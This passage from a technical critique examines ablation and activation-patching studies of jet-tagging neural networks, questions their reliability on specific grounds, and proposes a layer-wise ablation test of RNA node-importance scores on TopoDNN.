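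| L1H3, L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| L1H3, L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They interpret the low damage from removing both heads as redundancy. But in all four same-layer pairs, removing both heads does exactly as much damage as removing the second alone, and less than removing the first alone. Pairs from different layers don't show this pattern. The code may have overwritten the first head's mask with the second's when both were in the same layer, so that only the second head was removed. If the same code masked the ten heads outside the circuit, the AUC of 0.953 would also need to be recomputed.

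The patching results are even less reliable. For the corrupted input, Rai and Ganguly replaced each jet's particles with those of another jet from the same batch. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the clean runs and 0.089 on the corrupted ones, and every recovery score is divided by the first average minus the second, −0.068. The model's average logit difference is about 3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for background jets, a gap of 6.2. That divisor is about 1% of the gap, so a small shift in the clean or corrupted average could double the scores or reverse their signs.

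The head with the highest recovery score, 4.25, changed the logit difference by only about 0.29. Four of the other five had negative scores, and Rai and Ganguly used this pattern to label the heads as sources, relays and a readout. It is somewhat reassuring that the signs stayed the same when they swapped whole jets instead, but they patched only one of the five models and gave no error bars for the recovery scores. They explain the negative denominator by saying that the replacement particles come from a sample in which half the jets are tops, but that should make a top jet look less like a top, not more.

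They also added random noise to the particles, which made the model strongly favour "background" at every noise level they tested. They attribute this to the narrow momentum range of the training data and recommend corruptions built from real jets.

### An ablation test for the diagram

The same interventions would be simpler on TopoDNN, which has no attention heads. No published study appears to have ablated nodes in order of their RNA scores. Khot and colleagues came closest by masking 161 of PFN's latent values, but they chose those values by other rankings. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) removed neurons in order of several information measures. Class selectivity was a poor guide when neurons were ranked across layers, but in ReLU networks it correlated positively with performance when they were ranked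 within one layer. RNA scores aren't comparable between layers either, so the test should treat each layer separately.

A suitable test would work as follows:

1. Train TopoDNN at least five times from independent starting weights.
2. On the validation jets, rank each layer's nodes by RNA score (taking the higher of the two class scores), by relevance, by average activation times total absolute outgoing weight, and in many random orders.
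3. Set aside the nodes that are zero on every jet. Every measure of activity ranks them last, so including them would give all the rankings an easy win over random order.
4. Remove the remaining nodes from the lowest-ranked upwards, a tenth of the layer at a time, without retraining. Do this once with zero ablation and once with mean ablation.
5. After each step, record the AUC, the background rejection and the accuracy on each class, using the test jets.

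The curves should then be averaged over training runs, since a node's position in one network has no connection with the same position in another. Relevance should appear in both its plain and its differential form, because the two can give opposite orders. In the three-node network with the balanced h₃, mean ablation gives:

| Ranking | Order of removal | AUC after one node | AUC after two nodes |
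|---|---|---|---|
| RNA score | h₁, h₂ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Activation × outgoing weight | h₁, h₂ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Differential relevance | h₃, h₁ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random (average) | any | 1.0 | 0.83 |

Here the RNA score does worse than chance because it removes the constant node last. If TopoDNN has few such nodes, the score could do much better. An RNA curve well above the random one would support using the diagram to choose which nodes to remove. If the RNA curve were also close to the curve for activation times weight, that would suggest that training keeps the nodes' scales comparable. If it followed the random curve, a node's brightness would not indicate its importance.

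A shuffled control like Kousar and Zia's would help interpret the size of the damage. Ablating a node shifts the totals of all the nodes in the next layer, and the control would apply the same shifts to those nodes in a random order.

MB8S is a less suitable network to start with. Khot and colleagues trained it with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, at a rate of 20% in the first two hidden layers and 10% in the last two. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lose little performance until the share of units ablated exceeds roughly the dropout rate, so the first part of every curve would probably be flat however the nodes are ranked.

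The test can also score every node individually by ablating each of TopoDNN's 420 nodes in turn. Doing this on all 400,000 test jets takes about ten trillion multiplications, which a single modern graphics card can do in minutes. The rank correlation between RNA score and damage within each layer would directly measure how well brightness predicts importance, although ablating nodes one at a time would miss those that matter only as a group.
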